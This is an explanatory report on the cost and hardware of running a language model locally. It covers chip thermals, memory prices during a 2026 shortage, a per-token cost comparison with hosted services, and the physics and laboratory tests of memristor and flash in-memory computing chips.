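Thinner chips have more trouble with hot spots because they have less silicon to spread heat sideways. Nelson and Galloway (2018), in *Package Thermal Challenges Due to Changing Mobile System Form Factors*, simulated a chip with one busy core and thinned the silicon from 775 to 50 micrometres. The power the core could safely draw fell by about a third, judging by the scale of their chart, though their text gives almost 65%. Delivering power through the back of the chip, as planned for future processors, could make chips about 14 °C hotter for a similar reason, according to the Belgian research institute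 imec (2025).

Stacking memory on top of the processor shortens the wires that make reading parameters use so much energy, but the processor's heat then has to escape through the memory. In a simulation by imec, a data-centre graphics chip with four stacks of memory on top reached 141.7 °C, compared with 69.1 °C when the memory sat beside it under the same cooling, according to WhatPSU's *Imec Unveils Breakthrough in 3D HBM-on-GPU Thermal Optimization for Next-Gen AI*. Memory chips have to stay below 95 °C, the industry limit that *A3D-MoE* (2025) used in a similar simulation.

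imec got its design down to about 71 °C by merging memory layers, cooling the package from both sides and halving the processor's clock speed, among other changes. The slower clock made AI training take 28% longer, according to TechRadar's *HBM-on-GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators*. Single-user decode would probably lose less, since it needs so little arithmetic, so stacking may suit a chip built only to run models for one person better than it suits imec's.

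Another approach is to stand the memory chips on edge, with heat-conducting material between them. Chen, Lofrano and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond HBM-on-GPU*, simulated this and found that it lowered the peak temperature from 121.7 to 103.4 °C with the same amount of memory. Taller stacks held more memory but ran hotter. A 5-millimetre stack reached 100.2 °C with copper between the chips and 86.9 °C with diamond, though diamond is poorly suited to cheap home computers.

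Phone makers have long put memory on top of the processor to save space, but Samsung is moving away from this design. In the Exynos 2600, it halved the area of the memory package, moved the package to one side and put a copper block over the hottest part of the processor. Copper conducts heat 500 to 1,000 times as well as the plastics in a memory package, according to Samsung's *Introducing a New Package Architecture for Improved Thermal Efficiency*. SamMobile (2025) reports up to 16% less thermal resistance than in the previous chip, which would let the processor draw up to 19% more power for the same temperature difference across its package. The phone's case still sheds only about 4 watts, so the change should help more with short answers than with long ones. Android Authority expects Samsung's next chip to have its memory entirely beside the processor.

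## What the hardware and electricity cost

The price of memory usually limits people who want to run the example model on a desktop before heat does. Memory cost several times as much in late 2026 as it had a year earlier.

### The price of a suitable machine

The Mac prices in this table come from Daring Fireball's *Memory and Storage Configurations and Pricing for the New Mac Minis* (2026). The bandwidth of the small desktops comes from Tsai's *Mac mini 2026* (2026), and that of the M5 Max comes from PetaPixel's *Apple's New Mac Studio Supports Up to 512GB of Unified Memory* (2026). The figures for used cards come from UNIAN's *Експерти назвали 6 вживаних відеокарт* (2026), and those for the RTX 5090 come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

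| Machine | Memory | Price | Ceiling for the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac mini, M6 | 24 GB, shared | $1,100 | 10 tokens/s |
| Mac mini, M6 | 32 GB, shared | $1,300 | 10 |
| Mac mini, M5 Pro | 24 GB, shared | $1,700 | 18 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 48 GB, shared | $2,800 | 36 |
| Used RX 7900 XTX | 24 GB | $1,000 to $1,200, card only | 56 |
| Used RTX 3090 | 24 GB | about $1,500, card only | 55 |
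| Used RTX 4090 | 24 GB | at least $3,000, card only | 59 |
| New RTX 5090 | 32 GB | from $6,599, card only | 105 |

A complete computer that can run the model therefore costs at least $1,100. The 24 GB version leaves only 7 GB for everything else, so 32 GB is probably worth the extra $200. Someone who already has a desktop with a strong power supply gets much more speed for the same money from a used graphics card.

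New cards are poor value for this purpose. The 16 GB RTX 5080 can't hold the model, yet it sold for about $2,000, twice its launch price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*. More main memory is the cheapest option, at $434 for a 32 GB kit according to Engadget, but a model running from main memory generates only two or three tokens per second.

### How many people already own one

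In November's Steam survey, 2.3% of users had 24 GB of graphics memory, IT之家 reports. That figure excludes the 32 GB RTX 5090, but no card had more than 3.7% of users, so those with either 24 GB or an RTX 5090 probably made up less than 6%.

The survey's figures for graphics memory are unreliable. The share with 24 GB had been 5.4% in October, and the share with 16 GB fell from 26% to 17% in the same month, far faster than people replace their cards. Lilly (2026) suspects in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* that the survey counts main memory borrowed by graphics units built into processors. Valve, which runs Steam, has also fixed a fault that misreported some cards' memory, according to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings* (2026). Even by October's higher figure, fewer than one user in ten had a card that could hold the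 model.

Many more could run it slowly from main memory. At least 37% could, because they had 32 GB. The share would be as high as 59% if everyone who had neither 16 nor 32 GB had more than 32 GB.

### Machines for several hundred billion parameters

The July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash has 304 billion parameters and takes up 167 GB, according to Willison (2026). It fits on a $9,500 Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra chip and 256 GB of memory. Sanfilippo's two-bit compression shrank an earlier version to fit in 128 GB, and an M5 Max desktop with that much memory costs $4,800.

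GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, needs the 512 GB Mac Studio. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026) gives its price as $22,299. In March 2025, the previous model with the same amount of memory cost $9,499. The price of upgrading from 96 to 512 GB has risen since then from $9.62 to $37.26 per added gigabyte.

Pandey (2026) points out in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price* that two 256 GB machines cost less than one with 512 GB. The pair costs $19,000, about $3,300 less, but the two computers have to split the model and pass intermediate results over a cable.

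A machine that can run GLM-5.2 costs 17 times as much as a $1,300 Mac mini, and the model leads the example model by one point on the August index. Larger models recall more facts, but for most people that is a very expensive way to get them. Very few people can own such a machine. Mac users made up 2.25% of Steam's users in November, and only the most expensive Macs have enough memory for GLM-5.2.

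### Why memory became so expensive

Revenue from DRAM chips rose 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Manufacturers shipped only about 4% more DRAM, measured in bits. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* takes both figures from the research firm Counterpoint. If they cover the same twelve months, the average price per bit rose about 4.5-fold.

Counterpoint's average price was $1.90 per gigabit, compared with 20 to 30 cents before the shortage. This raised the cost of enough memory to hold the example model's 17 GB from $27–$41 to $258. Older types of chip cost even more per gigabit. A basic DDR4 chip for PCs, which holds one gigabyte, reached $27.50 in October after rising for 19 months in a row (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*).

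The cause is that AI data centres buy the memory that home computers need. A memory factory can process only so many silicon wafers, and the stacked memory beside AI processors takes about three times as much wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Each gigabyte made for an AI chip therefore displaces about three that could have gone into PCs. Data centres also need ordinary memory, because AI agents run much of their work on standard servers. In the third quarter, revenue from ordinary memory grew faster than revenue from stacked memory.

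Data centres can outbid home users because they get more use out of each gigabyte of memory. With batching, one copy of a model serves hundreds of people, while a copy at home serves one person and sits idle most of the day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sits in personal computers, though he later said people had taken the remark out of context.

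The same competition affects graphics cards. In Germany, the lowest price for an RTX 5090 rose from about €3,500 in early April to €5,999 by autumn, according to Hardwareluxx's *5.999 Euro* (2026), which attributes the increase to expensive graphics memory, limited supply and demand from people who want the card for AI. Hardwareluxx later reported that the price passed €8,000 before falling to €7,176 at the end of November.

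Prices of ordinary PCs have risen less. The research firm Gartner expected average PC prices to rise about 17% in 2026 and shipments to fall 10.4%, according to ConsumerAffairs. Shipments have since fallen more steeply. Hale (2026), in *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*, reported a 20% drop over twelve months in October.

The 17% understates the problem for anyone who wants to run AI models, because manufacturers can hold prices down by fitting less memory. Gartner expected memory and disk prices together to rise 130%, and memory's share of a PC's cost to go from 16% to 23%. If memory prices rose 130% and every PC kept the same amount of memory, that share would reach about 30%. Gartner's lower figure suggests it expected many buyers to get PCs with less memory, which would be no use for the example model.

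### When the shortage might end

Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ by several years. Gartner said it could last into the second half of 2027. Memory makers expect tight supply into 2028 and beyond, and SK hynix, one of the largest, expects demand to still exceed supply in 2030, according to UNIAN's *Steam розкрив, на яких відеокартах грають користувачі у 2026 році* (2026). The most optimistic forecast, from the financial firm BNK, is that prices will fall sharply in mid-2027, according to UNIAN's *Аналітика Steam визначила головну ігрову конфігурацію ПК наприкінці 2026 року* (2026).

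The consulting firm Deloitte expects no meaningful new memory factory capacity until 2029 or 2030, Rojas reports. Deloitte doesn't sell memory, so unlike memory makers, it doesn't benefit when customers worried about a long shortage sign long contracts at high prices. Prices could fall before that capacity arrives only if AI companies bought less than they now plan to. A buyer who waits six months will probably not save much, since the research firm TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise faster again in early 2027.

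### The cost of a million tokens

The cost of running a model at home has two parts:

Cost per token = (power × electricity price ÷ speed) + (purchase price ÷ tokens written in the machine's life)

An RTX 5090 that draws its full 575 watts and generates 60 tokens per second would take 4.6 hours and use 2.7 kilowatt-hours to generate a million tokens. At $0.17 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $0.45. The assumed speed is slightly higher than the 52 tokens per second Hessling measured with the example's predecessor.

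Artificial Analysis lists the hosted version of the example model at $0.47 per million tokens. This isn't comparable with the local cost, although the two look equal, because it is a blended price. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* defines the blend as seven parts cached input (text the service has already processed and stored), two parts new input and one part output (text the model writes). Artificial Analysis gives $3.00 per million tokens for output and $0.50 for new input, which implies $0.10 for cached input. Another host, Doubleword, also charges $3.00 for output, or $2.25 if the customer can wait.

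A fairer comparison counts everything a customer pays for each million tokens the model writes:

Hosted cost = $3.00 + (2 × $0.50) + (7 × $0.10) = $4.70

At the 7,300 tokens per second that FriendliAI measured on long prompts, an RTX 5090 at home can process two million new input tokens in under five minutes, using less than a cent of electricity. The cached text adds almost nothing, so electricity for the whole mixture costs about a tenth of the hosted price.

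The purchase price changes the result. This table spreads it over four years and varies how many hours a day the machine spends writing:

| Hardware | Electricity per million tokens | Total at 1 hour a day | 8 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New RTX 5090, $6,599 | $0.45 | $21.40 | $3.10 | $1.30 |
| Used RTX 3090, $1,500 | $0.37 | $9.30 | $1.50 | $0.70 |
| Mac mini M6 with 32 GB, $1,300 | $0.30 | $31.20 | $4.20 | $1.60 |

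The RTX 3090's figures are based on jeanfbrito's measurements of 32 tokens per second at 247 watts. The Mac's figures are based on assumed values of 8 tokens per second and 50 watts, because good measurements at the wall socket are lacking. The graphics cards also need a PC, which would add 8 to 15 cents per million tokens if it drew another 100 watts.

Compared with the hosted cost of $4.70, the used card pays for itself at about two hours of continuous output a day, the RTX 5090 at five and the Mac at seven. Few people need that much output. Five hours on the RTX 5090 produces over a million tokens, enough for roughly 20 of the software repairs that Luo and colleagues timed. Resale could lower the cost considerably, since a used RTX 3090 now sells for about what it cost new in 2020. But someone who buys during a shortage and sells after it could lose most of the purchase price.

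Electricity prices matter much less than hours of use. At $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, the RTX 5090's electricity would cost about $1.07 per million tokens, still far below the $20.90 that the card itself adds when used for an hour a day.

### When running a model at home is cheaper

Anyone who already owns a suitable machine saves money from the first token compared with renting the same model. Whether buying the hardware would save money depends on the kind of work.

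Casual chat doesn't justify the expense. Twenty 1,000-token answers a day come to 7.3 million tokens a year, which would cost about $34 at the hosted rate. The $400 Apple charges to go from 16 to 32 GB would take about twelve years to pay off. Leasing doesn't help much. An M5 Max desktop costs $48.99 a month before tax on a three-year lease, according to Digital Trends' *Apple's new Mac mini and Mac Studio are finally available*. A $20 subscription gives access to much better models.

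The case for buying hardware is stronger with coding agents, because they read about 355 tokens for each one they write. Even if a host charged the cached rate of $0.10 per million for all that input, the customer would pay $38.50 per million tokens written. The RTX 5090 would then pay for itself if it generated tokens for little more than half an hour a day, and the used RTX 3090 if it did so for about a quarter of an hour. This assumes that the home machine keeps its cache between steps and that the example model can do the job. It also ignores the owner's time, which is a large omission when some jobs take 15 to 20 times as long as they would with a hosted model.

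The customer may also not need this model, which is unusually expensive to rent. The median output price for open-weight models of similar size is $0.30 per million tokens, a tenth as much. Willison lists DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is 11 times the example's size, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. Electricity alone costs more than $0.27 on all three machines in the table. Even if DeepSeek gave no discount for cached input, the chat mixture would cost $1.53 per million tokens written, about the same as on a used RTX 3090 that runs eight hours a day.

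Hosts could also cut their prices further by giving up some profit, which a home user can't do. Chung and colleagues measured 0.31 joules per token for a similar model on a B200. At that rate, a million tokens use about 1.5 cents of electricity at household prices, so nearly all of the $3.00 must go on hardware, other expenses and profit.

### Reasons other than cost

Many people run models at home for reasons that have little to do with price. Engadget mentions that a local model works without an internet connection and that no data leave the PC. For a lawyer or doctor with confidential files, this privacy may be worth far more than a few dollars per million tokens. But it is complete only if the model stays offline, since each web search reveals something about the question to an outside company.

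Use of a local model is also limited only by its speed. An RTX 5090 writing 60 tokens per second can produce about five million tokens a day, and its owner can leave an agent running overnight without watching usage charges or a weekly quota. The developer also cannot take the model away. Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, so a company can build a product on it and keep using the same version for years.

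## How memristor crossbars calculate and what they could save

A crossbar array multiplies inside the memory that holds the model's parameters, roughly as the brain's synapses do, so the parameters never move. This could save the 0.68 joules (680 millijoules, or mJ) that an ordinary computer needs to read the example model's parameters for each token. The arrays themselves would use very little energy, but they also need converters, a KV cache and a great deal of silicon.

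### The memristor

The electrical engineer Leon Chua predicted the memristor in 1971. Circuit theory uses four quantities: voltage, current, charge and flux, which for this purpose is voltage added up over time. Resistors link voltage to current, capacitors link voltage to charge, and inductors link current to flux. No known component linked charge to flux, so Chua proposed one. Heidema, van Waarde and Besselink (2025), in *Learning in Memristive Neural Networks*, derive its behaviour from that link:

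Current = conductance × voltage

A memristor is a resistor whose conductance (the inverse of resistance) depends on the accumulated flux, which is the time integral of the voltage across it. Past voltages therefore set the conductance, and the device keeps that value when the voltage is off.

In 2008, researchers at Hewlett-Packard announced that they had made a memristor from a thin film of titanium dioxide. Part of the film conducted well and the rest badly, and a voltage moved the boundary between them. Whether this device is the memristor Chua defined is still disputed. Heidema and colleagues treat it as a physical device that fits their version of his definition. Critics object that its resistance changes because charged atoms move, and that magnetic flux, which Chua's argument started from, plays no part. Trejo Pizzo (2025), in *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks*,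 holds that no real device is controlled by charge alone, and models the state of the material separately. The dispute doesn't affect the calculation, which needs only a resistor that a machine can set and then read, and flash memory cells can also do this job.

### Multiplying with Ohm's law

A crossbar array stores parameters as conductances and receives inputs as voltages on its rows. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times its row's voltage. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a column add up:

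Column current = sum of (conductance × row voltage) over all rows

Conductance can't be negative, so each parameter gets two cells in neighbouring columns, and a circuit subtracts the second column's current from the first. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1, and a layer has to calculate:

First output = 3 × first input − 1 × second input

Second output = −2 × first input + 1 × second input

Let 0.1 volts stand for an input of 1, and a difference of 10 microsiemens (µS) between two cells for a parameter of 1:

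| | Voltage | First output, plus | First output, minus | Second output, plus | Second output, minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.2 V | 40 µS | 10 µS | 10 µS | 30 µS |
| Row 2 | 0.1 V | 10 µS | 20 µS | 20 µS | 10 µS |
| Column current | | 9 µA | 4 µA | 4 µA | 7 µA |

The first column carries 40 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 9 microamperes (µA). The differences are 5 and −3, the right answers. An array with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 such multiplications at once, which takes about ten nanoseconds in Trejo Pizzo's design.

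Inputs can be negative too. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) handles this in a flash memory array by giving each input a second row, so every parameter takes four cells.

### An estimate for language models

Trejo Pizzo estimates the energy of a large language model on memristors from a formula for one cell:

Energy per cell = conductance × voltage² × time

At 50 µS, 0.2 volts and 10 nanoseconds, each cell uses 20 femtojoules (fJ). For a model with 7 billion parameters, he multiplies this by 14 billion and gets about 0.3 mJ per token, not counting conversion. He describes the 14 billion as multiply-and-add operations, but a model does only one of those per parameter, or 7 billion. The total is still right because the model uses 14 billion cells, two per parameter, and current flows through every cell. At the same energy per cell, the example model's 54 billion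 cells would use 1.1 mJ per token, about 1/600 of the energy needed to read its parameters from ordinary memory.

He also projects about 0.2 mJ per token for a 3-billion-parameter model whose parameters are all −1, 0 or 1. His figures for existing chips are 800 to 1,800 times higher, although he claims an advantage of several thousand times in his abstract. He tested the calculation only by simulating a circuit of four memristors, without wire resistance or converters, so the test mainly confirmed that the simulator applies Ohm's law correctly.

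### The cost of converters

The rest of the machine is digital, so converters have to turn inputs into voltages and column currents back into numbers. Trejo Pizzo expects them to use more energy than the arrays but gives no figure for a language model. A formula from Houshmand, Sun and Verhelst (2023), in *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures*, makes an estimate possible:

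Energy per output conversion = (100 fJ × bits + 1 aJ × 4^bits) × voltage²

The second term quadruples with every extra bit and overtakes the first at about ten bits. With 256 rows per array, the example model needs about 105 million output conversions per token. At 1 volt, they cost:

| Precision | Energy per conversion | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.9 pJ | 0.09 mJ |
| 12 bits | 18 pJ | 1.9 mJ |
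| 16 bits | 4,300 pJ | 450 mJ |

By Trejo Pizzo's own rule, the converters need 16 bits, eight for the 256 levels of each cell and eight more for adding the currents of 256 cells. They would then use over 400 times as much energy as the arrays, and most of the saving would be lost. His 7-billion-parameter model would need about 120 mJ per token instead of 0.3 mJ. With 16-level (four-bit) cells, the converters would need 12 bits.

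The rule is conservative because it allows for every cell in a column contributing its maximum at once. Positive and negative contributions usually cancel, so a typical sum grows only with the square root of the number of rows. In *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design*, Andrulis, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore added one bit for each fourfold increase in rows, from 6 bits for 128 values to 9 bits for 8,192. Longer columns need fewer conversions, but each conversion uses more energy. Over a whole image-recognition network, columns of 512 and 2,048 values used the least energy.

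Language models seem to need more precision than that. *SMART-AIMC* (Chen, Stouraiti and Verma, 2026) simulated LLaMA-2-7B on arrays with 512 rows and a mixture of 9-bit and 12-bit converters. With exact eight-bit arithmetic, the model averaged 66.6% on seven reasoning tests. It averaged 65.8% when 12-bit converters handled 80% of the work, but only 59.9% when they handled about a sixth, even though the method assigned them to the most sensitive calculations. Twelve bits is therefore a reasonable assumption for the example model.

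Input converters matter less. At Houshmand and colleagues' 44 fJ per bit, they would add about 0.07 mJ per token.

In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) call the converter problem the "ADC wall" and write that a machine would ideally keep its signals analog until the final output. Trejo Pizzo wants to do this between arrays. But errors would then pass uncorrected from layer to layer, and the example model has 64 layers.

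### Attention and data movement

The KV cache changes from token to token, unlike the parameters, so Chen and colleagues leave attention to digital circuits. At 5 picojoules per bit, reading the example model's cache from ordinary memory takes 21 mJ per token after 8,000 tokens, about 20 times the energy the arrays use. With the longest context, it takes 690 mJ, as much as reading the parameters takes today, so crossbars would save only about half the total energy.

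Trejo Pizzo would instead write the keys and values into memristors that lose their state within milliseconds, which avoids wearing out permanent ones. But this cache has to last as long as the conversation. Even at the 5,000 tokens per second he projects for his smaller model, cells that faded after 5 milliseconds would hold the keys and values for only the last 25 tokens.

The example model's 48 Gated DeltaNet layers update their state with every token. Trejo Pizzo says hafnium oxide memristors, his preferred type, last for a million to a billion writes. At 20 tokens per second, memristors holding this state would wear out after 14 hours to 19 months of continuous use, so it should stay in ordinary memory as well.

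Data also has to move between arrays. A layer with thousands of inputs spans many arrays, so each array produces only part of each sum. If all 105 million partial sums were 16 bits long and crossed a whole chip at 600 fJ per bit, moving them would take about 1 mJ per token. Adding them close to the arrays would use less energy, and sending them between chips would use more.

### Energy of the array, the chip and the whole system

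Published figures for in-memory computing are hard to compare because they include different things. These estimates are all for the example model, with 12-bit converters and 8,000 tokens of context. An ordinary computer would need about 710 mJ for the same parameters, arithmetic and cache.

| What the figure includes | Energy per token | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| Arrays alone | 1.1 mJ | 650-fold |
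| Chip: arrays, converters and partial sums | 4.1 mJ | 170-fold |
| System: chip and KV cache | 25 mJ | 28-fold |

Only the last saving comes from a like-for-like comparison, and it is optimistic because it leaves out control circuits, power supplies and the rest of the computer. With 16-bit converters, the saving would shrink to about 1.5-fold.

Houshmand and colleagues found that most publications report only the peak efficiency of a single array and its converters. The best analog design in their survey reached about 1,800 trillion operations per joule. At that rate, the example model would need 0.03 mJ per token, about 1/800 of the system estimate.

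Chen and colleagues count more of the system's energy use. They estimate 16.9 trillion operations per joule for their arrays and 2.4 trillion for digital circuits, including memory traffic, which is a sevenfold advantage. (Two of the three work at EnCharge AI, which develops this kind of hardware.) The sevenfold advantage applies only to multiplication by parameters. It falls to less than fourfold after adding attention and the other digital steps, for which they give 1.24 trillion operations per joule.

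Their figures are also for prefill. The simulated chip uses SRAM, the fast memory found inside processors, and holds only about 2 million parameters at a time. It loads the rest as needed and uses each one for 2,048 tokens. In decode it would have to reload all 7 billion parameters for every token, using about 0.22 joules, or 270 times the energy of the calculation. Someone running a model alone would get the full energy saving only from arrays that hold every parameter permanently.

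### Wires, noise and wear

Wire resistance limits the size of an array. All the current for a row flows through one thin wire, so the far cells get less voltage than the near ones. If the wire had 1 ohm between neighbouring cells and each cell conducted 50 µS, the last cell would lose 9% of its voltage in a row of 64, 30% in a row of 128 and 68% in a row of 256.

Trejo Pizzo says the error grows in proportion to the number of rows. This understates the growth, because a longer wire has more resistance and also carries more current. His worked example is harder to believe. It assumes 1,000 ohms between cells and an error below 1% with 256 rows, but his own rule gives an error on the order of ten times the signal for those values. Smaller arrays would solve the problem but require more conversions. Cells with lower conductance would also help, but their weaker currents are harder to measure.

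Cells also vary, so two memristors that receive the same pulse end up with different conductances, and a controller has to write each value, read it back and correct it. Trejo Pizzo calculates that thermal noise would allow about 930 levels per cell and expects about 256, or eight bits, to be usable. Conventional devices typically achieve less than six bits, according to *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (Larsh, Biswas and colleagues, 2026).

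Moureaux, Lopes Temporao and Abreu Araujo (2026) simulated small arrays in *Multibit neural inference in a N-ary crossbar architecture* and found that random errors partly cancel when a column adds them up, whereas an error shared by all cells does not. More levels per cell reduce rounding errors but are harder to tell apart, so noisy arrays do better with fewer. In their main test, rounding alone reduced the share of handwritten digits recognised from 97.6% in ordinary software to 93.6% in a simulated array with four levels per cell.

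Because of this variation, a home user would need more than a model file to run a model. Ulmann and colleagues point out that nobody can simply copy trained parameters from one analog chip to another, because each chip distorts them differently. The model needs at least some tuning on the chip that will run it. Training it to tolerate noise can reduce the effect of these distortions.

Even a perfectly written cell drifts:

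Conductance after time t = starting conductance × (t ÷ starting time)^(−drift exponent)

With a drift exponent of 0.01, a cell would lose 16% of its conductance between one second and one year after writing. For that loss, Trejo Pizzo's formula gives 29 usable levels, fewer than the 32 that five bits can represent. Keeping 256 levels for a year would require an exponent of about 0.001. One digital correction could restore the outputs if all cells lost the same share, but cells drift by different amounts and eventually need rewriting.

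Reading can also disturb cells, and decoding reads every cell for each token. At the voltages in Trejo Pizzo's device model, a 3-volt write pulse changes a cell only about 50 times as much as a 0.2-volt read of the same length. A usable memristor needs a much sharper voltage threshold. Trejo Pizzo assumes one, at 0.6 volts, in his circuit simulation.

The molecular memristor that Larsh and colleagues model does better on several of these points. Its conductance doesn't change below 0.83 volts, it has 16,520 levels, and it survives a trillion writes. But each 80-nanosecond pulse moves the conductance by one level and takes 0.19 nanojoules. If the average cell needed 8,000 pulses, loading the example model would take about 85 kilojoules, as much energy as reading its parameters from ordinary memory for 125,000 tokens. That would be acceptable if the model stayed in place for months, but not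 if the user switched models every hour. Larsh and colleagues cite a projection of less than 100 attojoules per write for cells 10 nanometres across, which would make the energy needed for loading negligible.

### Cells and silicon

The example model needs 54 billion memristors if each parameter uses two. At the size of the molecular test cells, about 1.05 by 1.1 micrometres, they would cover a sheet of A4 paper. Suppose instead that a much denser process fitted each cell and its transistor into 0.05 square micrometres. The memristors and transistors would then take up 27 square centimetres, excluding any converters.

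Narayanan and colleagues list how many parameters existing test chips hold per square millimetre, including the surrounding circuits. The last two columns scale their figures up to 27 billion parameters and compare the result with the RTX 5090's chip of about 7.5 square centimetres:

| Memory | Parameters per mm² | Silicon for the example model | RTX 5090-sized chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D flash | 4.8 million | 56 cm² | 8 |
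| NOR flash, an older flat type | 410,000 | 660 cm² | 90 |
| SRAM | 137,000 | 2,000 cm² | 260 |
| Phase-change memory | 28,000 to 66,000 | 4,100 to 9,600 cm² | 550 to 1,300 |
| Memristors | 3,900 | 69,000 cm² | 9,200 |

The memristor figure, nearly seven square metres, overstates the area the devices themselves need. That chip used an old manufacturing process, and its memory cells took up only about 7% of the area. Converters and control circuits took up most of the rest, so shrinking the memristors alone would barely reduce the total.

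Flash does so much better because its cells sit in dozens of layers that share one set of converters. Only one layer in each stack can work at a time, but this matters little in decode, which goes through a model's layers in order anyway. Precision is a more serious drawback, because the flash array's errors are equivalent to storing each parameter in between three and four bits, while the example model's file uses about five.

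Memristors can also be stacked. Trejo Pizzo calculates that the area falls in proportion to the number of layers, while the temperature rise at the top grows roughly with the square of that number. A dense stack therefore needs low energy per read.

Mixture-of-experts models fit this hardware poorly, because every expert needs its own cells even if the router rarely picks it. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 125 billion parameters, would take about 260 square centimetres of 3D flash at the same density, nearly five times as much as the example model.

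## Laboratory tests of chips that calculate in memory

The largest analog in-memory chip in a November 2026 comparison by Narayanan and colleagues stores 76 million parameters, and the example model has about 350 times as many. Researchers have mostly tested such chips on small networks that recognise images or spoken words, so the results are better evidence of how accurately the arrays calculate than of how well they would run a large language model.

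### Memristor and phase-change chips up to 2023

*A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of NeuRRAM, a chip with about 3 million memristors in 48 arrays. Each parameter takes two memristors, so the chip holds about 1.6 million parameters. It correctly classified 99.0% of handwritten digits, 85.7% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test and 84.7% of spoken commands, roughly what software achieves with four-bit parameters. Wan's team ran every test on the chip itself, whereas earlier teams had often measured a few devices and simulated the rest of the network, which tends to overstate accuracy.

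Wan and colleagues multiplied the energy of a calculation by the time it took, and NeuRRAM's result was 1.6 to 2.3 times lower than those of earlier memristor chips. They measured only single multiplications with every cell of an array in use, and left out the energy for moving data between arrays. A separate programmable chip stored intermediate results and added up partial sums. The review *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* reports that NeuRRAM uses 2.3 times less energy than digital chips, but the original comparison was with other memristor chips.

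IBM has run larger networks on phase-change memory. Each memory device contains a material that conducts well when its atoms form a crystal and badly when they are disordered, and electrical pulses set how much of it is crystalline. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a speech recognition network with 45 million parameters spread over five chips and 140 million devices. The chips got 9.26% of the words wrong, compared with 7.45% in software.

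The chips did about 99% of the operations, and an ordinary computer did the rest, including one small layer that was too sensitive to noise. The researchers ran all 2,513 recordings through the first of the five chips, saved the results, fed them to the second chip, and so on, so the chips did not work together as a live system.

Each layer on its own was nearly as accurate as the software, but the combined loss of accuracy was greater than the sum of the separate losses, because errors in the early layers affected everything after them. That is a bad sign for the example model, which has 64 layers. Ambrogio and colleagues recovered some accuracy by spreading the most sensitive layer over more rows, so that random errors partly cancelled out. Before that improvement the error rate was 9.48%, and after a week of drift without recalibration it was 9.89%.

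The researchers also measured each chip's power use. A single array peaked at 20 trillion operations per joule, and the best whole chip reached 12.4 trillion. Including the estimated energy use of the digital circuits that a finished product would need lowered the system's efficiency to 6.9 trillion, about a third of the single array's. The least efficient chip used only 13 of its 34 arrays, but its communication circuits still had to run.

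The team calculates that its system would be 14 times as energy-efficient as the best one submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The calculation counts only the 3.57 watts for the analog chips and the estimated digital circuits, not the power for the rest of a computer, so the real advantage would be smaller.

A second IBM chip from 2023 has 64 arrays, each with its own converters, and room for 4.2 million parameters. One stated aim of *Deep neural network inference with a 64-core in-memory compute chip* is high accuracy without retuning the chip after loading a network. The chip lost 0.86 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and also ran a small recurrent network that captions photographs.

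### Language models on physical hardware

*Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* describes a later test in which IBM ran a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a phase-change chip. The model, ALBERT, uses the same parameters in all 12 layers, so it needs only 7.1 million analog parameters, which fit on one chip with four devices per parameter. On seven tests of understanding text, the chip scored an average of 1.8% below ordinary software.

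That result depended on training the model to tolerate the chip's errors, which had raised its average accuracy by 4.4%. Without that training, the accuracy loss would have been about 6%. Drift then lowered accuracy by roughly 5% over 30 days, but recalibration cut that loss to less than 1%. ALBERT classifies text, so the test did not involve generating an answer token by token with a growing KV cache.

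Memristors have also run a transformer that answers questions about pictures. *Perovskite Neuromorphic Engine for Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports accuracy close to that of a workstation with a graphics card, with 1.7% of the energy. A workstation runs small networks inefficiently, so the saving is unlikely to be as large compared with hardware designed for the job.

Williams, Jin and Papp used light to perform attention, one step of a language model's work. They trained the model around the response of an optical resonator, a device in which light circulates, and then sent the model's own data through a real resonator to explore text generation. The resonator did not replace the memory that holds the parameters, so this approach would not save most of the energy used in short conversations.

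### The 2026 flash chip

IBM and the memory maker Micron built a flash chip by bonding a logic chip to a flash memory wafer. It has room for 24 million parameters, and Narayanan and colleagues loaded it with an image recognition network that has 11 million. The chip did the multiplications for the layers stored in flash, and software did everything else. The network classified 95.96% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 96.39% when run in software. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, it scored 76.57%, compared with 79.80% in software.

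The larger loss with 100 categories hints at a problem for language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens. The evidence is weak, though, because image networks and language models differ in many ways.

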